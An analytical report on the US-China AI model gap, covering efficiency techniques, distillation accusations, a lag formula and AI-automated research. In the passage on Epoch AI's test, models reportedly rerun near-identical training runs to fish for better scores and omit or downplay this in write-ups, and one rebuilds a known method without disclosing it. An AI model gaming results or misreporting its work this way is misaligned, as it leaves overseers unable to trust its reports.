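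Routers also tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns more and scores higher next time, while experts that receive few stop learning. The experts are on different chips, so the busiest chip also delays the rest. In V3, DeepSeek corrected this by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed amount after every training step. With nearly 900 experts, a fixed correction is either too coarse or too slow, so Moonshot calculates the size of each correction from the scores in the latest batch.

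Sending tokens to experts on other chips takes time, and the first US export controls were meant to slow this kind of traffic. For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into groups, so that one group calculates while the data for the next is still being sent. It reports that this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and generating answers for reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. The method works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculates that a chip with the H100's 8-bit speed needs a connection of about 320 gigabytes per second to fit all of these transfers into the time spent calculating, and that a faster connection would bring little further benefit.

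### Cheaper attention and shorter numbers

A model relates each token to earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. The model also has to keep a record of every earlier token in the chips' memory. These demands are small for short texts but become large when a model writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning or works on a large program, as models now do in reinforcement learning and daily use.

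DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, so it reads only part of its record of past tokens. Some layers merge the records of neighbouring tokens into one entry, then use a quick 4-bit calculation to pick the entries most relevant to the current token. If each entry covered four tokens, a text of a million tokens would shrink to 250,000 entries, of which the model might read a thousand. Other layers pack far more tokens into each entry and read every entry. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for past tokens.

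Moonshot took a different approach in 69 of K3's 93 layers, where each attention unit stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers. For each new token, the unit fades the old contents, erases what it had stored under a similar key, and writes in the new information. The millionth token therefore takes no more work in these layers than the tenth. But such a table can't reproduce every exact word from far back, so the other 24 layers keep a compressed record of every token. With this mixture, memory use grows almost four times more slowly than if all 93 layers kept such records, though texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens need more memory.

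DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplication. In V4 it goes further and stores the experts' parameters in four bits. In the later stages of training it rounds them as they will be in the finished model, so that the model learns to tolerate the errors. Present chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so for now the change mainly saves memory. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. Moonshot uses the same combination of four and eight bits in K3.

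The developers reported these results themselves. Outsiders can check the savings in inference, because both companies published their models' parameters, but they can't check the savings in training without repeating the training.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

US developers can use all these designs too, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish them. A shared method helps whoever comes second, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the two sides at any given moment.

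Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and a rival that knows which ones succeeded can skip many of the others. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months later. OpenAI had published very little about its method, but competitors knew the approach could work and could direct their compute to it.

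Developers also adopt many of each other's methods in full. Jordan and colleagues proposed Muon, a rule for updating parameters, in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for K2, which it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, and DeepSeek later used Muon to train V4. K3's compressed attention record comes from DeepSeek-V2. Researchers also move between companies. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, previously worked at OpenAI.

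The export controls may have pushed Chinese researchers further in this direction. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently after the controls of 2022. Around major US policy announcements, copying of open-source language model projects also rose much more among Chinese developers than among American ones. The timing suggests the controls played a part, but the study can't rule out other causes, such as the general boom in language models after ChatGPT. The paper also found that outsiders often improve open-weight models after their release, but the gains were largest for small models, so they probably help little at the frontier.

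As methods improve, a given level of ability takes less compute each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8-fold to fivefold. In January 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold per year. Moonshot puts the gain from K2 to K3, which it released a year apart, at about 2.5-fold. Meta claims a gain of more than tenfold in a year for Muse Spark, but that is compared with a model that had disappointed many users.

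When training compute and algorithmic efficiency grow quickly, a developer with much less compute can stay only months behind. Suppose a Chinese developer always has a tenth of its US rival's training compute, both increase theirs fivefold a year, and both use the same methods, which become three times as efficient each year. Each company's effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) then grows 15-fold a year, so the Chinese company reaches its rival's present level in about ten months. If it had a third of the training compute, it would need about five months.

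Most measured lags are shorter than ten months. US companies may not put all of their extra computing power into the models they release, since they also use it to serve more users and run more experiments. Chinese developers may have better methods, or public tests may overstate how good their models are. Distillation could also explain part of the shorter lag.

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, an assumption that researchers dispute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested important inventions from 2012 to 2023 in small training runs. Together with others from the literature, these accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while Ho and colleagues' method implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Most of the difference came from the switch to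 the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over older networks grows with the size of the run.

If new methods generally help more in larger training runs, a shortage of chips reduces both a company's computing power and its benefit from those methods. The effect is probably modest for China's leading developers. They already use transformers in runs of around 10^25 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of many other inventions hardly changed with scale. A future method that works only in runs of 10^27 FLOP would matter more, because a Chinese company might read about it and be unable to use it.

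Moonshot came close to the frontier with K3 partly through efficiency and partly by training a bigger model, as American developers do, on Nvidia chips that it mostly rented abroad. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, so even with the same number of tokens Moonshot would have had to triple its pre-training compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts this with DeepSeek's approach of activating an ever smaller share of the model.

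### What distillation transfers

In the most thorough kind of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible next token, which are far more informative than the finished text. DeepSeek does this with its own models. To make V4, it first trained separate specialist models in fields such as maths and coding. It then had a single model write answers and shifted that model's probabilities towards those of the specialists.

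A company that wants to learn from Claude or ChatGPT normally gets only the text they produce. It can collect their answers and train its own model to imitate them, or ask the American model to grade its own model's work. The text is still useful because a good answer to a hard programming task shows how to divide the problem, which tools to use and when to check the result. Without such examples, a developer has to pay experts to write them or let its model find solutions through reinforcement learning, with many failed attempts for each success.

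Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, three times as many answers as R1-Zero generated during all of its reinforcement learning. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of V4-Pro's pre-training data. Distillation on this scale could plausibly replace a good deal of post-training, but it couldn't replace pre-training, which gives a model most of its knowledge and requires most of the chips. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that a model with weaker pre-training also gains less from the later stages of training.

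The student model doesn't obtain the teacher's parameters, design or training software, and it learns mainly about the kinds of tasks covered by the questions put to the teacher. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests. She says the pupils may get excellent scores without having learned as much as the scores suggest. Chinese models trail by longer on private tests than on public ones, which fits her comparison, though tuning to the public tests could also explain the difference.

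### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the alleged accounts would have broken its rules whatever their purpose.

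In April, the White House also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, a week after Moonshot announced K3, the administration accused the company of using distillation to copy from Anthropic. It also said it supported open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This position would let it punish particular Chinese companies without restricting models that many American businesses use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

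On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed accusation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed which US models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

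China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called the charges "groundless" and credited scientific self-reliance. A year earlier, in material published with its R1 paper in the journal *Nature*, DeepSeek had said that it did not deliberately use OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models or the other five companies.

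Some Chinese developers probably distilled US models on a large scale, given how specific the accusations are, but how much it helped them is much less certain. Numbers of accounts and exchanges don't measure a model's ability, and neither the companies nor the agencies have published an estimate of how good the Chinese models would be without distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, cited distillation in July when it called for tighter export controls.

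Several analysts give more credit to engineering. Neaher attributes much of K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the computation needed for attention to about a tenth because they lacked the computing power for the wasteful version. Burke's explanation accounts well for low prices and the handling of long texts, but less well for ability, since more efficient attention doesn't in itself make a model better at maths.

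tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China produces itself (chips, talent and data) from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and returning staff as well as distillation. They consider distillation the part most worth attention, because it plausibly matters a lot and US companies can do something about it.

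### The countermeasures and the nine-month estimate

Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers report that the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. This can do more damage than a refusal, because the developer may not realise that it is training on bad examples. The researchers also report that the models' text carries a statistical fingerprint, which is typically made by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret rule. A reader would not notice the fingerprint in one answer, but the company can detect it across many and may find traces of it in a model trained on them.

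That account comes from *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, an article in the technology publication The Information, as summarised in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). The article also reports a widely repeated estimate that DeepSeek researchers made in internal discussions in October. They reckoned that the gap between the best US and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if US companies stopped distillation completely.

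Later accounts made it less clear that the nine-month estimate considered only distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), for example, mentions the nine months in its headline together with export controls and the distillation crackdown. The researchers made the estimate a month before the remote-access rule reduced Chinese companies' supply of rented chips, so it doesn't include that rule's effect. It is also an informal guess that reached the public through unnamed sources, though its starting point of three to six months matches what DeepSeek had published about V4-Pro's reasoning ability.

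If the researchers are right, distillation shortens Chinese developers' lag by three to six months, and without it they would still be only nine months behind. The calculation above, based on a tenth of the compute and no distillation, gave a similar lag of ten months. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because modest changes to the assumed growth rates change the calculated lag by several months.

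Early evidence of the crackdown's effect is mixed. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, and its lag of about three months is among the shortest on record. Moonshot had probably gathered much of that model's training data before September, so models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.

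### What the shortage costs

Chinese researchers don't claim that efficiency makes up for the missing chips. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US developers had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and others were putting enormous amounts of it into next-generation research, while "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

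Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be growing, because US companies keep many of their strongest models to themselves. Yao Shunyu was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within five years. But he also said that Chinese researchers, though very good at getting the most out of a few chips within an existing approach, aren't willing to take risks on the next one. More chips wouldn't fix this directly, but the shortage probably makes it worse, because a company that can run only a few large experiments will choose the ones most likely to work, and those tend to be the ones a competitor has already tried.

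The shortage also affects customers. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Moonshot and ByteDance had repeatedly restricted access to their models. Z.ai cut sales of its programming subscription to a fifth of their earlier level in January, then raised prices, and offered refunds in April. DeepSeek's service was down for almost 12 hours in late March. AI agents make the problem worse because they can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. When developers restrict access, they also lose revenue they could have spent on chips, and they collect less of the usage data that could have improved their next model.

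Chinese developers try to get more out of the computing power they have. Moonshot had an early version of its K3 model do most of the work of speeding up the software that runs on its chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, while GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, was still unfinished. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

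The remote-access rule threatens larger training runs more directly. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. If it loses all its computing power abroad, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months. GLM-5.5 may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many of his colleagues were thinking of giving up training AI models.

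## Whether the computing advantage becomes a lasting lead

As long as a developer has a tenth of its rival's training compute, but uses the same methods and increases its compute at the same rate, it stays a fixed number of months behind. A simple formula for that lag shows what would have to change for the US lead to grow.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leading developer's effective compute grows by a factor of G every year, and its training compute is R times the follower's. The follower can also imitate the leader, which reduces the compute it needs by a factor of d. If d is 3, the follower needs a third of the compute that the leader needed to reach the same ability.

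The follower is then as capable as a developer with d/R times the leader's present effective compute. The leader passed that level some time ago, when its own effective compute was smaller by a factor of R/d. At a growth rate of G a year, the time since then is

lag in years = ln(R/d) ÷ ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A reasonable value for R is 10, the central estimate for the top five developers on each side. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, G is 12. The lag is then 11 months if imitation saves nothing (d = 1) and about six months if d is 3. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured d and both R and G are uncertain, so the table shows the lag for a range of values of each.

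| Case | R | d | G | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 3 | 12 | 5.8 |
| No saving from imitation | 10 | 1 | 12 | 11.1 |
| Larger saving from imitation | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Low estimate of the compute ratio | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3.3 |
| High estimate of the compute ratio | 18 | 3 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Doubled compute ratio | 20 | 3 | 12 | 9.2 |
| Slower growth | 10 | 3 | 6 | 8.1 |
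| Faster growth | 10 | 3 | 30 | 4.2 |

The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does. If both sides expand fourfold in a year, the difference in the number of chips also grows fourfold, but the follower stays the same number of months behind. The lag grows only if R rises or if d or G falls. Even then it grows slowly, because each doubling of R adds 3.3 months when G is 12. If US developers increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers fourfold, the lag would lengthen by about one month a year, too little for current measurements to detect.

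Recent data provide a rough check on the formula. Counted by location, the US had about five times China's computing power in March 2025 and about 11 times at the end of 2026. Under the formula, that increase should have added almost four months to the lag, but the general lag stayed at three or four months. Some of the increase may not be real, because the five-to-one figure came from a very incomplete dataset. Chinese companies also rented more chips abroad, which a count by location leaves out. And d may have risen as Chinese developers got better at copying.

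The formula can also be solved for d. With R at 10 and G at 12, a lag of three months implies that d is about 5, and a lag of eight months implies that it is about 2. The nine months that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly expected without distillation would put d at about 1.6. These estimates are only residuals, though, so they include any errors in R and G. For example, if Chinese developers put a larger share of their chips into training than American ones do, d will look larger than it is.

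The formula uses a single number for ability, but the lag differs between skills. It also gives a negative lag when d is larger than R, which is impossible because nobody can copy a method before someone has invented it. In practice d must shrink as the follower gets close. It might also shrink suddenly if the next important method worked only in very large training runs. R and d may not be independent either. Anthropic points out that distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power, so a tighter supply of chips could both raise R and lower d.

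### The case for a lasting lead

People who expect a lasting lead think that a computing advantage reinforces itself, because a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find better methods sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research speed grows with the square root of the researchers' labour and the square root of the computing power for experiments. In that model, ten times the computing power makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and four times the labour makes it twice as fast.

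The AI Futures Project argues that talent will hardly matter. It supposes that China might end up with two to four times as much research talent as the United States, and compares this with an extreme case from its own forecast. In that case, AI systems as good as the best human researchers enlarge the talent pool a thousandfold, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast because computing power limits it. The group concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers". But if the same relationship held for smaller increases, four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast, which is a substantial gain. The group's argument that methods leak is stronger, though it applies to American discoveries too.

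More computing power also lets a country use its models more. Lennart Heim, writing for RAND in spring 2025, compared AI systems to virtual employees. With about ten times China's computing power, the United States could employ about ten times as many, including in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Heim also expected export controls to hurt China more as training clusters grew. A Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and would have to supply more electricity and coordinate three times as many chips.

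The AI Futures Project estimated that export controls made computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that they spent around a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as US companies did. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies bought less than a sixth as much new computing power. A company with more chips can train a better model, and if customers keep choosing the better model, that company earns more and can buy more chips. This depends on customers being willing to pay for a model that is only a few months ahead, and many ordinary tasks don't need the best model.

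Anthropic combines these arguments in two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. US companies release a much stronger model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Data centers run by Huawei and Alibaba then spread through poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough.

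If the formula is right, better enforcement alone would not be enough for the first scenario. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China if it tightened the rules. Even if imitation saved nothing, that ratio would give a lag of just under 12 months, and a lag of 24 months would require a ratio of 144.

The ratio could rise well above 11 if Chinese developers had to rely on Huawei, which by one estimate makes between 1/43 and 1/111 as much computing power as US companies. Suppose all foreign supply and rental of new chips stopped at the end of 2026, US computing power then grew 2.5-fold a year, and Chinese developers kept their existing capacity but could add only Huawei's output. The ratio would rise from 10 to between 28 and 42 by the end of 2028. The lag would then be 11 to 13 months with d at 3, or 16 to 18 months without any saving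 from imitation. Anthropic's range is therefore possible by the end of 2028, but mostly its lower half, and only if the controls work almost perfectly.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Its scenarios also leave out the case where the government tightens the controls and Chinese developers still stay about six months behind, though the measured lags make that quite plausible.

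### Objections and replies

Quick imitation is the most obvious reason to doubt that the lead will grow. In a report on the US–China contest, JPMorganChase treats it as certain that China "will develop comparable technology" to Anthropic's Mythos models. US companies have begun to hide more by policing distillation and holding back some of their strongest models. But the AI Futures Project notes that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. Secrecy can therefore reduce d, but it probably can't remove the saving altogether.

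Open-weight models make imitation easier for everyone, because a developer can start from a rival's finished model. They also threaten the revenue behind the argument for a lasting lead, since a customer can run a nearly equal model for the cost of the chips. Anthropic answers that large companies still adopt open-weight models less than closed ones, that investors doubt whether the developers of open-weight models can make money, and that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models private. But Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro with open weights. Keeping more Chinese models private wouldn't clearly help the United States anyway, because a Chinese company that sells access to a closed model may earn more to spend on chips.

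China could also make its own chips in much larger numbers. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* calculates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 3.2-fold a year. Nvidia grew more slowly from the same starting point. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that Chinese chipmakers "will continue to advance from 7nm and beyond". But revenue is a poor measure of computing power, particularly when many customers have no other supplier.

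Nvidia is also improving its chips. Epoch AI notes that the company claims its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous Blackwell generation, with another generation due in 2028. Huawei's plans for 2026 included a chip less powerful than its best existing one. CFR thinks this may mean that Chinese factories were struggling to make Huawei's better designs. One of Huawei's largest server systems needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, according to the AI Futures Project, even though Huawei built it with Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory.

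The disagreement is largely about timing. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. China's spare electricity will be of little use until it has those chips to power. The group accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI progress is slower than it expects and the decisive years come in the 2030s. Chinese chip production is therefore a much stronger objection for someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy by 2028 than it is for the AI Futures Project.

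US growth could also slow because training runs are getting more expensive and grid connections take a long time to get. Suppose US training compute grew only twofold a year while Chinese training compute grew fourfold and methods kept improving threefold. R would halve each year, and with d at 3, a six-month lag would shrink to about three months in the first year and disappear in the second. But Chinese companies cannot currently grow that fast because they are short of both chips and money. This objection therefore also depends on Chinese factories producing far more chips.

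Others accept that the US may keep the best model but think it matters more how widely a country uses AI. Anthropic partly agrees. It lists domestic adoption, sales abroad and political stability alongside model ability, and says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. Heim replies that adoption needs chips too, so the US advantage in computing power would help even if the models were equally good. China could still get more value from each chip, for example by using it in factories rather than for chatbots. If adoption matters more, the US lead in model quality is less important, but that is no reason to expect the lead to shrink.

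### AI systems that speed up AI research

The strongest reason to think a modest advantage could become a large one is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, calls the growing delegation of this work to AI "AI R&D automation". Better models do more of the research that leads to further improvements. Researchers often call this loop recursive self-improvement if it no longer needs people. The institute is uncertain how far and how fast this will go, and says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

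OpenAI and Anthropic already report a great deal of automation in AI development, though both are describing their own products. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging to running experiments. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

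*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an independent test by Epoch AI of whether a model could carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the final analysis. Epoch picked a recent method called SDPO, in which a model in training teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method. Each had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, but no internet access.

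Neither model came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. With the same amount of training time, and excluding gains outside the task, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods it knew about. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would produce a better-looking score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A human researcher would have had to check all of the results.

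By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. These results suggest that AI can't yet reliably copy even a published method without human help, which matters for Chinese developers as well.

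The test covers just one invention, and its budget of 3,000 GPU-hours was small. That much computing costs $6,000 at $2 an hour, and Khatri and colleagues used more than a hundred times as many GPU-hours to study reinforcement learning. But a second test had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the article concludes that agents aren't yet capable of open-ended research.

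### The evidence from Anthropic

A company can benefit from AI that can't do research alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much faster the company as a whole was improving its models. METR is an evaluation group where Cotra works, though she had no part in the assessment. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

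METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion. Public tests of AI research skills are becoming less useful too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports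 that public models are quickly getting better at this work and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Cotra argues that if the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so all of the extra progress has to come from better methods, which would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of two to three because AI may explain only part of the speedup. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't provide, so in her model the pace of improvement in methods rises only with the square root of labour productivity. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she puts the present figure at about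 ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Both figures are rough, since Cotra's depends on a very simple model and Anthropic's on staff members' impressions of their own work.

These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI had a model carry out a research project on its own, while Anthropic's researchers choose the questions, reject bad results and leave much of the rest to Claude. Anthropic's staff also use models that the public doesn't have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is visible when unreleased models are included. Comparisons between US and Chinese models usually omit unreleased models, so they could miss the start of a widening gap.

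Automating AI research matters to the US lead over China mainly because AI researchers run on chips. In Cotra's model, a Chinese company with as many human researchers as its US rival but a tenth of the computing power would find new methods about a third as fast. If AI did nearly all the work, the company would also have only a tenth of the research labour, and might find new methods only a tenth as fast. This is an upper limit on the disadvantage, because ten times as many AI workers rarely get ten times as much done, and a follower can still copy methods. But automation makes chips more important and human talent less important.

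### Whether a few months would matter more

If research speeds up equally on both sides, the lag in months gets shorter. Suppose ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so that doubling the pace of progress raises G from 12 to 144. With R at 10 and d at 3, the lag falls from about six months to three, but the difference in ability stays the same because each month brings twice as much progress. If US progress has accelerated, the gap in ability could therefore be growing in late 2026 even if the lag is steady at three months.

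The result is very different if only the leader speeds up. With the leader at 144 and the follower still at 12, a six-month lag grows to about nine months after one year and 15 after two. After that, it grows by six months every year. This is the clearest way for the present advantage to become the long lead that Anthropic describes, and it could happen even if the compute ratio stayed at ten to one.

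This is unlikely to happen in so pure a form. Chinese developers can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best public ones, and Anthropic says they already use American models to speed up their research. A model that doubles the pace of research in San Francisco in October will probably have an equivalent in Beijing the following year, but Chinese developers might lack the chips to run enough copies of it. How much that would slow them down is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument. No one has published a measurement of research speed at a Chinese developer to compare with METR's.

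In more extreme forecasts, even a short lead matters a lot. If progress became 25 times as fast, as in the AI Futures Project's example, a three-month lead would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace. That speedup, which is far larger than one doubling, happens in 2027 and 2028 in the group's scenario. Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings, that the real world is several months ahead of that schedule.

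A lead of a few months can matter even without such acceleration. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese model becomes able to find the same bugs half a year later, most will already be fixed. This advantage depends on the leader using the time well and on software owners installing the fixes. For someone choosing a model to summarise documents, a six-month lead would hardly matter.

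### The record of predictions

In one of the earliest dated predictions, made in October 2024, Kevin Xu wrote in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024) that the gap would grow once American companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The chips arrived in enormous numbers and the gap in computing power widened, but the gap between models mostly did not. The general lag stayed at three to four months, and only the cybersecurity estimates allow for a small increase. According to a news report on the MEXC website (2026), Stanford's AI Index showed the gap shrinking from a double-digit percentage in 2023 to 2.7%, though percentages of this kind mean little. Xu's prediction in the subtitle, that Blackwell would turn the "chip war" into a "cloud war", has held up better. By 2026 Chinese companies got more of their computing power by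 renting abroad than from any other source, and the US government moved to stop it.

| Prediction | Made in | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap widens in 2026 (Xu) | October 2024 | Yes for computing power, mostly no for models |
| Small sums soon stop being enough to make a competitive model (Amodei) | January 2025 | Partly |
| Chinese models match US ones during 2025 (RAND) | April 2025 | No on Epoch AI's index |
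| China is not about to overtake the West in computing power (Epoch AI) | July 2025 | Yes |
| China stays three to six months behind through 2028 (AI Futures Project) | 2025 | Yes so far on most general measures |
| A US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is possible with tighter rules (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Too early to tell |

Amodei was right that competitive models would get more expensive. Moonshot's K3 probably took about six times as much pre-training compute as V3. But he also argued that this would make DeepSeek's success hard to repeat, and several Chinese companies have since repeated it. Heim overestimated Chinese companies by predicting that their models would match US ones. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index in 2025 or passed OpenAI's o3, although some came close on popular leaderboards. Heim had expected the match to be temporary and unimportant, so the error barely weakens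 his larger argument about how widely the US could use AI.

The AI Futures Project has forecast the lag between Chinese and US models most accurately, but partly for the wrong reasons. It assumed that China would pool its chips and so have at least half as much computing power as the leading US project. In fact, the leading US developers have about ten times as much as their Chinese rivals. Chinese models stayed close anyway, so imitation and good engineering probably helped them more than the group had expected.

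Epoch AI made its prediction in reply to Huang, who had said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in chips. The forecast was safe because chipmaking bottlenecks take years to remove. Forecasts of how quickly AI would speed up research have been less accurate. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, while METR estimated a speedup of about twofold at Anthropic.

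Anthropic's forecast will be hard to judge even in 2028, because it depends on what the government does. The remote-access rule and the crackdown on distillation meet some of its conditions, but both began only in autumn 2026. If they work as intended, China's lag should reach about nine months during 2027, based on a guess by DeepSeek's researchers.
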